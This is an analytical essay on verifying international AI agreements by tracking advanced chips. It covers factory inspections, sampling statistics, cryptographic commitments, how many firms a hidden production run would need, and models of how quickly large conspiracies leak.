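Much of this work starts from Shavit's scheme for checking rules on AI training, in which inspectors need a complete list of chips to sample from. To compile the list, an international consortium of governments would monitor production lines at every advanced chip factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. The consortium would follow wafers and dies from plant to plant until each chip reached its owner, whose name would go into a directory. If parts disappeared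 on the way, the last company to hold them would be responsible. Governments would look for new factories by tracking sales of the machines that print chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain why inspectors should track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a building large enough to attract attention. The chips still have to come from a few factories. Inspectors would first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under watch.

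*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes inspectors who stay at a data centre permanently, and suggests the same arrangement for chip factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) places more emphasis on tracking who holds the chips. Under its approach, inspectors would check the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

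The most specific text on factory inspections is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Monitoring would begin with fabrication and cover high-bandwidth memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. But the article leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip factory to an annex that has not been written yet.

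The literature on factory inspections is thin. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include some form of production tracking, but only three include factory inspections. Those three are by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues, whose *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The draft treaty is not among them, presumably because of the missing annex.

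| Proposal | At the factories | After the factories |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Monitoring of production lines; secure transport of wafers and dies | Directory of owners; random checks |
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspections, possibly by resident inspectors | Registry of chip locations; detection of illegal trade |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections and production tracking | Registry; inspections and cameras at data centres |
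| Baker and colleagues | Production tracking | Random custody checks until destruction |
| Harack and colleagues | Inspections and production tracking | Registry |
| Draft treaty | Monitoring from fabrication to assembly; possible production caps | Approved transfers to declared data centres |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking from fabrication; a halt at any factory that inspectors cannot track | Monitored data centres; a search for existing chips |

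### Inspectors and cameras inside the plant

A resident inspector could watch workers destroy rejected packages, which would block the easiest way to hide good ones, passing them off as rejects. Visiting inspectors would see only the scrap the plant had kept for them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a nuclear precedent for monitoring the production of equipment. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for continuous monitoring of the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Methods at sites monitored this way included counting and numbering items, surveillance, and daily inspections.

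Inspectors could do some of the counting with cameras. Shavit suggests continuous video of key machines, and the best ones to film are those that every accelerator has to pass through, such as the machines that place dies and memory stacks on an interposer. A camera aimed at the loading hatch would show each carrier of wafers going in without revealing the machine's settings. TSMC's estimated 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month would fill 2,800 carriers of 25, or about 93 a day, which is few enough to count easily. Missing even one carrier would still matter, because 25 wafers are enough for 400 B300s.

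The plant's staff would work beside these cameras, so inspectors would need to know if someone had covered one or replaced its recording. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident cameras like the ones the IAEA uses, which inspectors check on site. If a camera failed for a night, inspectors could recount the stock the next morning.

### Checks at the gate

The United States and the Soviet Union used gate checks to verify the missile ban in their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed inspections of certain former production plants for 13 years. Inspectors could keep a permanent watch on a plant's perimeter and gate, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it. This let them check what left the plant without seeing how the plant worked. The Soviet plant was at Votkinsk and the American one at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk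 had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage, so inspectors could not rely on outward appearance.

Accelerators are harder to check this way than missiles, which need large vehicles to move them. A suitcase could hold hundreds of packaged accelerators, so inspectors would have to cover every exit and open the boxes. A chip's function is also difficult to judge from its appearance, according to the notes to the draft treaty. But accelerators are easier to recognise than most chips, because an X-ray or a teardown would reveal their unusually large dies with memory stacks beside them.

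Unfinished parts are recognisable too. An uncut wafer with about 60 large dies looks quite different from one with more than 600 phone processors, so an inspector at a foundry could sort most wafers by eye. One carrier of 25 wafers could hold enough dies for almost 800 B300s.

A gate check covers only the plants that inspectors know about. Russia later developed a missile that violated the 1987 treaty, and Baker notes that the United States accused it about five years after development began.

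### Stock audits and sealed shipments

Inspectors should count stock for a material balance at several plants on the same day, because a packager missing 2,000 memory stacks could otherwise borrow some from another plant until the inspectors left. Short notice helps for the same reason, since a company could drive 2,000 stacks to another city in 24 hours. The IAEA's older agreements required inspectors to give 24 hours' notice for certain visits, and the newer Additional Protocol reduced this to two hours or less.

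Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans. Nuclear inspectors do this to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest it for data centres. In a packaging plant, it might reveal a second production line that the cameras don't cover.

Inspectors could seal shipments between plants. One inspector would watch workers pack a box of dies, then close it with a numbered seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Another would check the seal and count the dies at the packaging plant. The first inspector has to watch the packing because the seal would prove only that nobody had opened the box since, and the packing list could still be false.

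The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, along with approval and a chance for inspectors to observe. That is feasible for deliveries to data centres, but dies and memory stacks move between plants constantly. Packaging starts about 8 weeks before sale, so a two-week wait for each shipment would substantially lengthen production. Regular routes would need standing approval, with inspectors choosing which shipments to open.

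### How many items to check

Inspectors can't examine every accelerator, but a random sample is often enough. Suppose a country declares N accelerators and d of the entries are false, meaning that the chip is missing or is a dummy. If inspectors check n entries, each false one has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk of a miss that the verifier will accept, and solving for n gives

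n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If a list of a million entries contains 10,000 false ones, the sample size needed to keep the risk of missing them all to 5 percent is 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)), or about 300. Reducing the risk to 1 percent would take about 460 checks.

| False entries in a list of 1 million | Checks needed for 95 percent detection |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
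| 100 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 259,000 |

The sample size depends much more on the share of false entries than on the length of the list. A list of 10 million entries, 100,000 of them false, also needs about 300 checks. But if the number of false entries stays at 10,000 while the list grows to 10 million, the sample has to grow to about 3,000.

In Shavit's calculation, the number of chips inspectors must check also grows with the number the owner has. The aim is to find at least one chip that took part in a forbidden training run, and a run of a given size needs a certain number of chips no matter how many the owner has. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90 percent probability within 30 days, inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year if the owner had 100,000 of them, and 77,200 if it had 10 million.

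These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise every false item they check. Reading labels would not have exposed the replicas described in the Super Micro indictment. If a quicker test exposed only half of the dummies, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 300. Inspectors also have to choose which entries to check themselves, after the country has submitted its list, and read each chip's electronic identifier so that one genuine chip can't stand in for several.

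Lists compiled honestly also contain mistakes. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong because of a typing error or a lost chip, 300 checks have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one error. Inspectors should therefore respond to a single failure by asking questions and checking a larger sample before they accuse anyone. For ambiguous findings like this, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps that begins with a request for clarification and can end with partial penalties.

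To find undeclared chips, inspectors can pick chips from a shelf or production line and look for their identifiers on the list. Sampling from the list itself cannot reveal these chips, because they have no entries. If a factory made 1,050,000 accelerators, listed only a million and kept them all together, about 63 checks of physical chips would probably find an unlisted one. Inspectors cannot pick chips that have been moved to a secret building, so they have good reason to sample at the packaging plant, where listed and unlisted chips may have to share the same machines.

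Baker found that the IAEA's older nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In three of them, it learned of the facilities mainly from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Factory inspectors would probably depend on outside tips as well.

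### Committing to a list without publishing it

A list is more useful if the company that owns it can't change it after learning what the inspectors have found. The company can guarantee this with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list's contents while keeping them secret. Publishing the whole list would also work, but it would expose the company's output and customers.

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work out unknown data from its string, or find two pieces of data that share a string.

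Suppose a packager has made four accelerators, A, B, C and D.

1. For each accelerator, it writes a record with the identifier, the date and the recipient, and adds a long random number. Identifiers follow a pattern, so without the random number an outsider could guess records and test them.
2. It hashes each record, which gives four strings.
3. It joins the strings for A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
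4. It joins these two new strings and hashes them once more. The final string is the root of the tree, and the packager publishes only that.
5. Later, an inspector finds accelerator C in a data centre and asks for its record. The packager reveals the record and its random number, the string for D, and the combined string for A and B. The inspector repeats the hashing and checks that it produces the published root.

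The inspector learns nothing about the other three accelerators. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. Even for a million accelerators, the root would be only 64 characters long with a common hash function, and the packager would have to reveal just 20 strings to prove that one record belongs to the list.

If the packager later changed C's recipient, the record would no longer match the published root. The commitment therefore proves that the record hasn't changed since publication, but not that the record was true or the list complete. A packager deceived by a front company would commit to the wrong recipient in good faith, and a packager could leave out 50,000 accelerators and still publish a valid root for the rest.

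Omitting a record becomes riskier because, if an inspector finds an accelerator without one, the packager can't add it and claim it was there all along. Everyone must receive the same root, since a company could otherwise keep two lists and show them to different verifiers.

Commitments would also make comparisons between companies more reliable. A memory maker and a packager could both publish roots for the same month before seeing each other's records. Neither could then adjust its list to match the other's, though they could still agree on false numbers beforehand. Shavit applies the same principle to AI training, where developers would hand over hashes of their training records and reveal the contents later, on a computer that both sides trust.

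### Trade secrets

Chip companies would have good reason to object to inspections. A foundry's yields and machine settings are among its most valuable secrets, and its customers don't want competitors to know how much they order. An inspector might also come from a country with a rival foundry.

Inspectors can do much of the checking without learning these secrets. They can count products through gate checks and cameras at loading hatches without seeing how the plant makes them. Baker and colleagues describe computers, guarded by both sides, that take in large amounts of confidential data but release only a short result. Their proposal concerns AI models, but it would also suit factory records. A memory maker and a packager could load their full lists of serial numbers, and the computer would report only those that failed to match. At 32 bytes each, even 80 million serial numbers would need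 less than 3 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer could compare them.

Some checks would still require an inspector to enter the plant. Baker argues that states accepted similar risks in nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout their visit. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is less reassuring for a foundry than for a data centre. Nobody can copy a building just by knowing its location, but knowing how TSMC achieves its yields could help SMIC improve its own. Inspectors would therefore have to avoid seeing the machine settings, even though the printing machines' logs are the best evidence against a foundry that records one product as another.

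### Consent from Taiwan, South Korea and other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would depend on factories in places that neither government controls. The draft treaty cites a precedent for Taiwan, which isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC.

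The political difficulty would be greater this time. The draft treaty's governing council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Taiwan would have to open its most important industry to a body partly run by China, which claims the island as its own. Taiwan might find inspectors from other countries easier to accept, but China would then have to trust their reports.

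South Korea could join the treaty directly, but it would have no vote on the council unless the two founding members admitted it. Its memory makers would still be among the most closely inspected companies in the world. The draft's one substantial benefit for members is that they could keep buying AI chips, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden. That matters less to Taiwan and South Korea than to most countries because they make the chips and the memory, though both would want to keep their customers.

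China would have to open its own factories too, and accept audits at two hours' notice. Equipment checks there can currently take weeks or months to arrange.

### Cost

Inspections would cost little compared with the chips. A factory that runs day and night needs about five people for each inspector on duty, so a scheme with four inspectors on duty at each of 40 plants would need 800 people. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, including travel and support, they would cost $240 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 alone was almost 450 times that amount.

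It would still be a large organisation by the standards of arms control, since the IAEA had only 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit estimated that sampling chips in data centres worldwide would take about 232 more inspectors. He assumed that the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspecting AI hardware would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

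The companies might worry more about delays. If opening a shipment held up a packaging line for a day, the lost production could cost far more than the inspector's salary. Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspections one of the few methods governments could use immediately, because most of the others they reviewed need years of research.

### Chips made before the agreement

Factory inspections would do little about accelerators already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to remain trackable even if an agreement has to cover very small quantities. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, but that would not help with existing chips either.

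The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and would require it to update the register at least every 90 days. Sales records and electricity use would help honest governments find clusters that companies had failed to report, but would be much less help in finding clusters that a government was hiding.

Small sites are especially hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, while one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. They set the limit for reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts because, in a test on a set of images, software found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents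 might escape detection if a government actively concealed it. They suggest a rough upper limit of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster, because that is how many chips investigators might be unable to trace to an owner.

If no new chips were added to a hidden stock, it would become less important as its chips wore out and newer ones outperformed them. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability, so an old stock could remain dangerous for longer than its age suggests.

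The number of existing chips has grown quickly while researchers have worked on these proposals. When Shavit published his scheme in 2023, he warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might never locate. By July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten were using a figure of 20.2 million for the total.

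## How many firms would have to take part in a cover-up

To hide accelerators, someone has to falsify or omit a record, and everyone else whose records would reveal this has to lie or at least say nothing. The number of companies involved ranges from one, when an owner resells its servers without telling anyone, to about six, for a secret production run of Nvidia's accelerators. This number can overstate how hard a cover-up would be, because all six companies may take orders from one government.

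| Route | Who must lie | Who need only stay silent | Whose records would contradict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale after delivery | The owner, and usually a reseller or front company | Brokers, shippers, warehouse staff | Customs authorities; the manufacturer's monitoring software; the manufacturer's serial numbers, if a chip turns up elsewhere |
| False scrap or yield at one plant | The plant's managers | Staff who sort rejects; whoever takes the hidden parts | The designer's test data; suppliers' delivery lists |
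| Secret production run | Designer, foundry, memory maker, packager, tester, substrate supplier | Server makers, shippers, suppliers of blank wafers and chemicals | Any of the six that tells the truth |
| Chain under one government | Officials and the staff who prepare declarations | Almost everyone else in the factories | Foreign suppliers of machines and memory |

The number of firms that have to lie depends partly on whose records the verifier collects. A substrate maker can supply a packager as usual and keep accurate books as long as nobody asks to see them. It joins the cover-up only if a verifier requests its delivery list and it hands over a false one. If the verifier collects records from the foundry alone, a cheat needs only the foundry's help. Each additional supplier whose records the verifier collects is another firm the cheat has to persuade.

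### Resale after delivery

An accelerator can be resold without the knowledge of the companies that made it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged only three people. They named no other executive of the company, according to Fortune (2026), although Liaw sat on its board. If the allegations are true, more people must have helped move the servers and relabel the replicas, but they could have done so without knowing where the servers were going.

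Odd paperwork can pass without anyone objecting. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes shipments in the C4ADS data with no recorded weight or insurance and with suspiciously round values. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which could be innocent because Vietnam has chip-testing plants. Two companies dominated the imports into Hong Kong, and one of them traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025. A customs broker could have handled these shipments without falsifying anything, simply by not asking questions.

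Resale can also grow without a large conspiracy. The gap between Megaspeed's imports and its catalogued equipment is about 50,000 processors. If those processors had been diverted, twenty similar companies could hide a million accelerators without knowing about each other.

Import totals could reveal resale on that scale. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips. If a country imported far more chips than chip owners there declared, a verifier would know that some were missing, though not who had them.

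Published AI models may offer evidence from outside the supply chain. Before training, developers fill a model with pseudorandom numbers, whose arrangement depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* says that Will Depue, an American researcher, reported in November 2026 that traces of this arrangement can survive training. He found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. For one DeepSeek model, he reproduced 445 rows of the starting values exactly on a B300, but not on an older H100. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models he tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

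Depue's method identifies a type of chip but not its location, and Chinese companies could have rented Blackwell chips abroad. It also requires the finished model, which a government with a secret stock of accelerators would have no reason to publish.

### False scrap at one plant

A foundry that hides working dies as scrap still has only part of an accelerator. To use the 6,300 hidden H100 dies in the earlier example, someone would also need 31,500 memory stacks and a packaging line. The foundry needs at least one more dishonest firm, or a customer with spare stacks and its own packager.

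A packager can hide accelerators more easily because the units it falsely reports as rejects are already complete. If it also does the final test, it can hide them without help from another manufacturer. At TSMC's late-2025 capacity, each percentage point of yield equals about 11,000 B300s a month. A plant with an actual yield of 99 percent could declare 95 percent, which is still within the normal range, and have about 45,000 undeclared accelerators a month, or 540,000 a year.

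That is an upper limit, because a yield four points below that of similar products would attract attention.

The designer's participation matters most. A packager that secretly kept good packages would be stealing from the designer, Nvidia, which would have a strong reason to investigate. If Nvidia wanted the hidden accelerators for itself, nobody would be losing money, so the main commercial safeguard would disappear. The number of dishonest firms would rise only from one to two, but the accelerators would be much harder to find.

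### A secret production run

A hidden batch of 100,000 B300s would need 200,000 logic dies, 800,000 memory stacks and 100,000 substrates. If 60 percent of the dies were usable, the foundry would have to process about 5,300 logic wafers. At 16 packages per wafer, the packaging line would process another 6,250 wafers. Spread over a year, the packaging work would use less than 1 percent of TSMC's late-2025 packaging capacity.

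The batch is small for each plant, but several firms handle it. If the verifier collects every firm's records, the designer, foundry, memory maker, packager, tester and substrate supplier would all have to lie to hide it. For Nvidia, those six jobs might involve five firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC, SK hynix, KYEC and Ibiden, since TSMC can both make the dies and package them. If the chips skipped outside testing, only four firms would have to take part.

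The designer could further reduce the number of firms involved by deceiving its suppliers. It might order more memory than it needs, store the surplus openly and later report some of it as damaged. The memory maker could then give the verifier an accurate delivery list without taking part in the cover-up. The designer and packager would still have to account for 800,000 memory stacks.

Some products involve more firms. Google's accelerators also involve Broadcom, which designs and ships them with Google. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. To hide 5 percent of those, or 40,000, both companies would have to report false figures, unless one had deceived the other. For an accelerator made entirely by Samsung, two firms might be enough.

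Other customers might notice a secret run because it would use capacity they wanted. IFP reports that suppliers described the main inputs as severely oversubscribed in 2026 and that some buyers offered twice the normal price. CNAS (2026) quotes a Broadcom executive on the limits of TSMC's capacity. A foundry could easily blame a 1 percent shortfall on a bad month, but a million hidden B300s in a year would take more than 7 percent of the packaging capacity, which TSMC would find harder to explain to its largest customers.

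### A chain that answers to one government

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist with intelligence work and keep it secret, so the government could order Huawei and its domestic suppliers to report matching false numbers. The government could also collect accurate reports from the companies and change the figures before giving them to a foreign verifier, in which case the companies would not have to lie.

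Few people would need to know about the false declaration. An engineer at SMIC might know exactly how many wafers the plant finished without knowing what number the government had declared. Thousands of employees could therefore hold evidence of the fraud without realising it. If the treaty required each country to publish its declared totals, some of those employees would see the discrepancy and could report it. Publication would expose commercial information, but annual national totals would reveal much less than a list of each company's customers.

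The best records for contradicting a false account would be held abroad, by companies such as ASML and Samsung, but they will become less useful as China replaces foreign machines and memory with its own.

### Why six firms may not provide six checks

Suppose each of six firms has a 50 percent chance of refusing to join a cover-up, and each decides independently. The chance that all six agree is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. If one company does the work of three of the six, only four decisions remain, and the chance rises to about 6 percent. If a single government decides for everyone, the chance is 50 percent. The 50 percent refusal rate is invented, but the result depends heavily on the number of separate decisions whatever rate one assumes.

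Firms under separate ownership can still depend on the same customer. A supplier that expects a large share of Nvidia's $390 billion in purchase commitments has a reason not to contradict Nvidia's figures.

Suppliers may also share an auditor. PricewaterhouseCoopers has long audited both Nvidia and Micron. It may use the same methods and make the same mistakes in both audits, so its approval of both companies' accounts is weaker evidence than approval by two unconnected auditors. Financial auditors check whether a company has valued its inventory fairly, but they don't normally count every memory stack or check whether an accelerator belongs on a treaty declaration.

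Ownership is another reason to look behind company names. ASE owns SPIL, so their packaging records come from one corporate group. Ownership can also be secret. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world for decades, and some customers chose it because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages.

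A company's headquarters and factories may be in different countries, so *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the supply chain positions linked to a country's companies separately from those on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam's territory has four, including chip packaging and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone establishes government control.

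Micron has its headquarters in Idaho but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. The US government can pressure its managers, while the Taiwanese and Japanese governments can send officials into its plants. An inspector would count Micron as one company, but up to three governments could influence what it discloses.

The choice of suppliers can change the number of governments involved without changing the number of firms. Nvidia, TSMC, SK hynix, KYEC and Ibiden have headquarters in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If Micron replaces SK hynix and the Taiwanese company Unimicron replaces Ibiden, all five firms are based in the United States or Taiwan. A verifier should therefore try to compare records from suppliers in several countries.

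China might still doubt that four friendly governments provide four independent checks on American accelerators, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for their defence. The United States would have better reason to doubt the checks in China's supply chain, since the Chinese government has direct authority over the companies.

### The 98.5 percent estimate in *AI 2040*

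The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a prominent proposal for a US–China agreement, assumes that suppliers' records would reveal almost all existing chips. It describes a scenario, Plan A, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 and were still revising it in late September, according to the Japanese company Timewell. Co-author Halstead led the modelling of covert projects, which has its own supplement.

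Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the supplement estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of Plan A, so he is not an independent commentator. Most chips are in giant data centres, which each use as much electricity as a small city and are hard to hide, so investigators would look for those first. They would trace the remaining chips to their final locations through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites where the other side could send auditors.

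Accounting for 98.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in the total used earlier would leave about 300,000 missing. To reach that level, investigators would have to locate the chips whose owners they already know and find about 4.2 million of the 4.5 million that public data do not link to a particular company, mostly in private records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is 5 percent of the total and more than three times the 300,000.

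A country could scatter 300,000 missing chips widely. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. The missing chips would fill 60 such clusters, and one training run could use several of those clusters.

The estimate is least convincing for China. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia's records for those chips may end with a front company in another country. Huawei's customer records would cover its own accelerators, but the Chinese government could alter those records. To reach 98.5 percent, investigators would have to find most of the smuggled chips in large data centres or rely on China to declare them.

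Under the plan, both governments would order manufacturers to supply new chips only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to the factories. Alexander says this is easy because all the manufacturers are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". But the same influence could support a cover-up. If Washington can make TSMC admit Chinese auditors, it may also be able to make TSMC mislead them. Auditors from both countries would reduce that danger if they could count wafers and packages themselves, but not if they only read the companies' records.

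The size of the hidden share matters because Plan A assumes that each side hides as much as it can. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a secret project using 1.5 percent of the computing power would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous. A project using 5 percent would presumably need less time. The authors' 80 percent interval is wide, and at its optimistic end only about 0.1 percent of computing power would escape monitoring. They have said that they disagreed about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain.

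A secret project could also benefit from other people's research, since Plan A would make all AI research public. The plan deliberately relies on more computing power instead of better algorithms, so that a hidden project has less to copy. Plan A also argues that investigators would probably detect a secret project after it started, and that better lie detectors would make this easier by 2040. If so, investigators could still catch a cheat after the first count of chips, but the argument depends on technology that does not exist yet.

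*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals and would destroy things the essayist values. Other critics object that the chip controls would create a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, which is small compared with the roughly 30 percent by which the price of computing power falls each year. He also acknowledges that enforcing a ban can expand government power and encourage evasion. Evasion matters here because a rule that makes legal chips harder to get also raises what buyers will pay a dishonest owner.

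### Do large conspiracies leak?

People often argue that a secret shared by thousands of employees cannot last. A simple model makes the claim testable. Suppose N people know the secret, and each has the same small probability p of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. After t years, the probability that someone has exposed it is

1 − e^(−Npt)

The table gives the probability that a cover-up would be exposed within five years. With 1,000 insiders, that probability is 2 percent if p, each insider's chance of exposing it in a given year, is 0.000004, and 99 percent if p is 0.001. The argument therefore depends on p, which is very hard to measure.

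| People who know | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 39% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The low rate comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to test popular conspiracy theories such as a faked Moon landing. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he estimated p from three secrets that were exposed. One was the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 staff as insiders and assumed a 50% chance of exposure within six years, which gives a rate of about 0.000004 per person per year.

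Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above in that it caps the rate of exposure at one a year, however many people know. For a faked Moon landing involving NASA's 411,000 workers, it gives a 95 percent chance of exposure within about 3.7 years. At Grimes's rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would have only a 4 percent chance of exposure in a decade.

The rate could be too high or too low. Grimes could use only secrets that had come out, so the true rate may be lower. But he counted every NSA employee as an insider, although most probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.0001, and the chance that 1,000 insiders would expose a secret within five years rises from 2 to 44 percent.

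His other two cases show how much the answer depends on the example. Misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory, with an assumed 500 insiders, gives a rate 60 times as high as PRISM's. The other case was the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The doctors had published results in medical journals since the 1930s, so the study was hardly a secret in the usual sense. The public reacted in 1972, after a newspaper reported it.

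Wartime codebreaking at Britain's Bletchley Park suggests a low rate of exposure is possible. About 10,000 people worked there at its peak, and the main secret did not become widely known until 1974, almost 30 years after the war. With no public exposure in roughly 300,000 person-years, a standard statistical rule puts the rate below 0.00001 per person per year with 95 percent confidence. However, many of those people knew only a small part of the secret, and Bletchley Park is famous partly because it kept its secret so well.

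A verifier can learn of a cover-up that the public never hears about. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, while the British public knew nothing of the work there. Under a treaty between the United States and China, one engineer who contacted the other country's intelligence service could be enough to prompt an inspection. The rate of leaks to a verifier is therefore probably higher than a rate based on newspaper reports.

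Small, separate groups can also lose less from a leak. Suppose twenty resellers, each with 50 insiders, hide 50,000 accelerators apiece. At a rate of 0.0001, the chance that at least one group is exposed within five years is 39 percent, the same as for a single conspiracy of 1,000 people. But exposing one group would reveal only 50,000 of the million accelerators, while one informant at the designer might reveal all million if they came from a secret production run.

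Governments can try to raise the rate at which insiders expose secrets. United Nations (2025) lists whistleblower protections among four ways to verify what AI developers do, alongside audits, software and hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest using whistleblower programmes to find hidden data centres. An American bill would give informants a share of smuggling fines. If such measures raised the rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 per insider per year, the chance that 1,000 insiders would expose a secret within five years would rise from 5 to 39 percent. These measures would help least in a country where an informant could not safely collect a reward.

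### The memory makers' price-fixing cartel

The three companies that now make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, once secretly conspired to fix DRAM prices. Samsung and SK hynix, then called Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices between April 1999 and June 2002, according to Justice Department announcements. Infineon of Germany and Elpida of Japan also pleaded guilty, and the four companies paid fines totaling $729 million. The European Commission found that the cartel began in July 1998 and included Micron, which it granted immunity.

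The memory makers' cartel is good evidence that rivals with separate owners in different countries can coordinate false dealings for years. Its victims included Dell, IBM and Apple, which had experienced purchasing departments and strong reasons to look for overcharging. One Micron sales manager also admitted to withholding and altering documents that a grand jury had demanded, so investigators could not assume that a memory maker's files were complete or accurate.

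But Micron, a member of the cartel, helped expose it. The European Commission gave Micron immunity for revealing the cartel, and the company avoided prosecution in the United States by cooperating. Competition authorities offer such deals to make conspirators distrust each other, since any member could confess first, gain immunity and leave the others to face penalties.

By 2007 American prosecutors had charged 18 people. If they were the only insiders and the 3.2 years before exposure were an average wait, the leak rate would be about 0.017 per person per year, roughly 4,000 times Grimes's figure. If 200 people knew, the rate would be about 0.0016, almost 400 times his figure. Neither rate is a reliable forecast, because both come from a cartel that failed and ended after the Justice Department began to investigate.

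Price-fixing is also easier to hide than a secret production run. A few sales managers can agree on a price by phone while their factories keep making the same number of chips. To hide 800,000 memory stacks, a company would need help from people who run production lines, warehouses and shipping departments. Each stack is also a physical object with a serial number, and an inspector might find it years later.

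Immunity worked against the cartel because the companies feared prosecution. A chip company that hides accelerators on its own government's orders has no reason to fear prosecution at home. A foreign verifier would have to offer other incentives, such as continued access to customers and equipment for companies that tell the truth, or safe residence abroad for employees who do. TSMC or Samsung might value that access enough to reveal a cover-up. SMIC would have far less to gain, because it has already lost much of its access to foreign equipment and answers to the government giving the order.
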